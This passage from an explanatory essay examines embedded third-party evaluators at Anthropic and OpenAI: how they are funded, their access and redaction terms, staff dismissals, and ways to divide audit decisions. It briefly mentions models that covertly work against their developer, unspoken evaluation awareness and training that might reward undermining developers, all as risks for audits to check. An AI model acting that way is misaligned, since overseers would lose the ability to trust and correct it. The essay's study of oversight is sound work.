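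In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding embedded evaluation. It presents paying evaluators directly as a temporary solution, and says that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources". A pool would stop any one developer from cutting off funding to an evaluator it disliked, though developers together could still press for a smaller pool.

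METR takes no payment from AI companies or their executives, but developers give it free use of their models. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use and its access to unreleased models create an incentive for "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

METR depends on donations and announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. The article also reports an allegation by the writer Kevin Bass, which Protos has not verified, that some of METR's support comes from organisations funded by Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The allegation includes no evidence that a donor changed a finding.

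Transluce publishes figures on such ties. In 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and nothing from the companies themselves, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The policy would allow paid evaluations if Transluce disclosed them, but it had carried out none when it last updated the policy. Readers may still worry that Transluce will go easy on a company whose employees provide so much of its revenue, but they can see how large the possible conflict is.

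### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors work for a public authority, whereas Anthropic chose its own evaluators.

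Amodei said evaluators could publish their findings, but Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. It could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to become "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

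Chiodo and Edwards also object to putting evaluators in the company's office at all. Chiodo worries that they will join the Friday drinks, make friends and find it harder to criticise the company. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would weaken these friendships, but their replacements would need time to learn how the company works.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on the same day as Amodei. But according to two people quoted anonymously in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in negotiations over the details on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval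 over the full text of reports.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had already experienced the problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. The two groups also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators had influenced their judgment while drafting, editing and redacting, even though OpenAI wasn't paying them.

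### What the companies have agreed to since

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which has the same kind of publication rights as the middle tier but much wider access.

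METR can say publicly that a redaction was excessive, but not what it removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Other METR researchers can't see the team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on something else.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical commentary, quotes many of the terms.

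| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Four months; conditions on publishing what staff say |
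| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo's terms resemble Anthropic's on redaction, since OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. They are stricter about conversations with staff, since Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

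thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and they can speak only to certain people. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and plans a longer Transluce assessment with wider access in early 2027.

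### Three dismissals at OpenAI

These arrangements can work only if employees feel able to speak to evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. It gave him this reason only verbally and without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking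 too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang warned that the dismissals would make the remaining staff afraid to raise concerns.

OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says an internal investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It also says the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. OpenAI denies that the decision to fire them had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and it has not published the evidence from its investigation.

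An outsider can't tell from these statements which account is right. A company may have good legal reasons not to discuss former employees, but it could also use confidentiality to hide a bad reason for dismissing them. Either way, employees who saw the dispute might reasonably say less to the next evaluator.

In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reports that the researchers wrote a letter asking OpenAI to keep its commitment to embedded auditors and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR later proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private. A written list of what employees may share in those interviews would protect employees who follow it and give the company a fair way to identify those who don't.

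### What each kind of access can support

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can estimate how often it fails under the conditions she tested. She can check the pharmacy chain's 2% claim if she has a good sample of parents' questions. But she can't tell how many earlier audits the chain ran, or whether it changed the assistant just before her audit.

Access to a model's internals may help explain a failure or reveal one that the tests missed. It can also support methods such as importance sampling for very rare failures. But full access to a model's internal activity doesn't guarantee an answer, as shown by the attempts to detect unspoken evaluation awareness described earlier.

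Some questions concern the company more than the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. A model can cause harm while only the developer is using it. The risk also depends on whether the company monitors all its agents and how it responds when a monitor raises an alarm. To find this out, an auditor needs to read logs and talk to staff.

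Auditors may need access to a developer's staff as well as its documents. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". He exaggerates, but an employee can show an auditor which of those documents matter. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, a standard few evaluators could meet for a large developer.

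Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests starting from the developer's safety claims and trying to verify or falsify each one. This ties the auditor's access to what is needed to check specific claims. For example, if OpenAI claims that its training never rewarded a model for undermining its developers, Apollo needs training records to check this, and a large sample of the finished model's answers would be a poor substitute.

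In January 2026, Brundage's new organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), published a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can support. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to the model. Level 4 would give "treaty-grade" assurance, strong enough for countries to base an international agreement on it.

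The levels describe how much assurance an audit gives, not how safe the model is. A level 4 audit could show with little doubt that a model is dangerous, and a harmless model might have had only a level 1 audit. A certificate should therefore state both the verdict and the assurance level. AVERI itself has possible conflicts of interest to disclose. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies and AIUC, whose certification business could gain from wider demand for audits.

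### Dividing the decision

None of the six candidates has the knowledge, independence and legitimacy to make the decision alone, so it is probably better to divide it. A public body could set the tolerable failure rate after hearing from the people at risk, and several auditors could measure the model's actual rate. An accreditor would check the auditors' methods, and users could challenge the result.

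Sharing the decision among several organisations would be slower than leaving it to one. A single public testing body could keep its methods consistent and build up expertise, but a mistake in its method would affect every verdict. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

The companies with the most to gain may influence the public body that sets the tolerance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. His proposals may be good, but he leads a company that they would regulate. The public body could reduce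 the risk of industry influence by publishing its reasons and the expected harm to each group, as in the table of 10,000 parents. A concession to industry would then be harder to hide in a technical-looking percentage.

**Measuring with several auditors.** Suppose a single auditor has a 5% chance of passing a bad assistant and a 20% chance of failing a good one. If three auditors make independent errors, the result depends on how they combine their verdicts:

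| Rule | Bad assistant passes | Good assistant fails |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor decides | 5% | 20% |
| Two of three must pass it | 0.7% | 10% |
| All three must pass it | 0.01% | 49% |

Requiring two passes out of three reduces both errors. But auditors who use the same judge model and questions will share many errors, as panels of judges do, so the real error rates could be close to those of a single auditor. Three audits also cost more and need more staff, and METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It would make sense to reserve three full audits for systems that could do serious harm and use one for an assistant that suggests email subject lines.

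An accreditor can test whether auditors find planted faults and report their own errors honestly. Approval alone is weak protection, as the failures of government-approved credit-rating agencies showed. The accreditor would need to repeat its checks, publish the results and suspend auditors who do badly. If it depends on auditors' fees, it will have a reason to be lenient with them, just as auditors have a reason to be lenient with the developers who pay them.

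Auditors could let users contest their verdicts. A parent who receives a dangerous answer could send it to the auditor, who would rerun the question and publish the result. Such complaints can reveal situations nobody thought to test, but they can't show how common a failure is, because people complain about some failures much more than others. If the assistant recommends a slightly excessive dose and the child seems fine the next morning, the parent will probably never know the answer was wrong.
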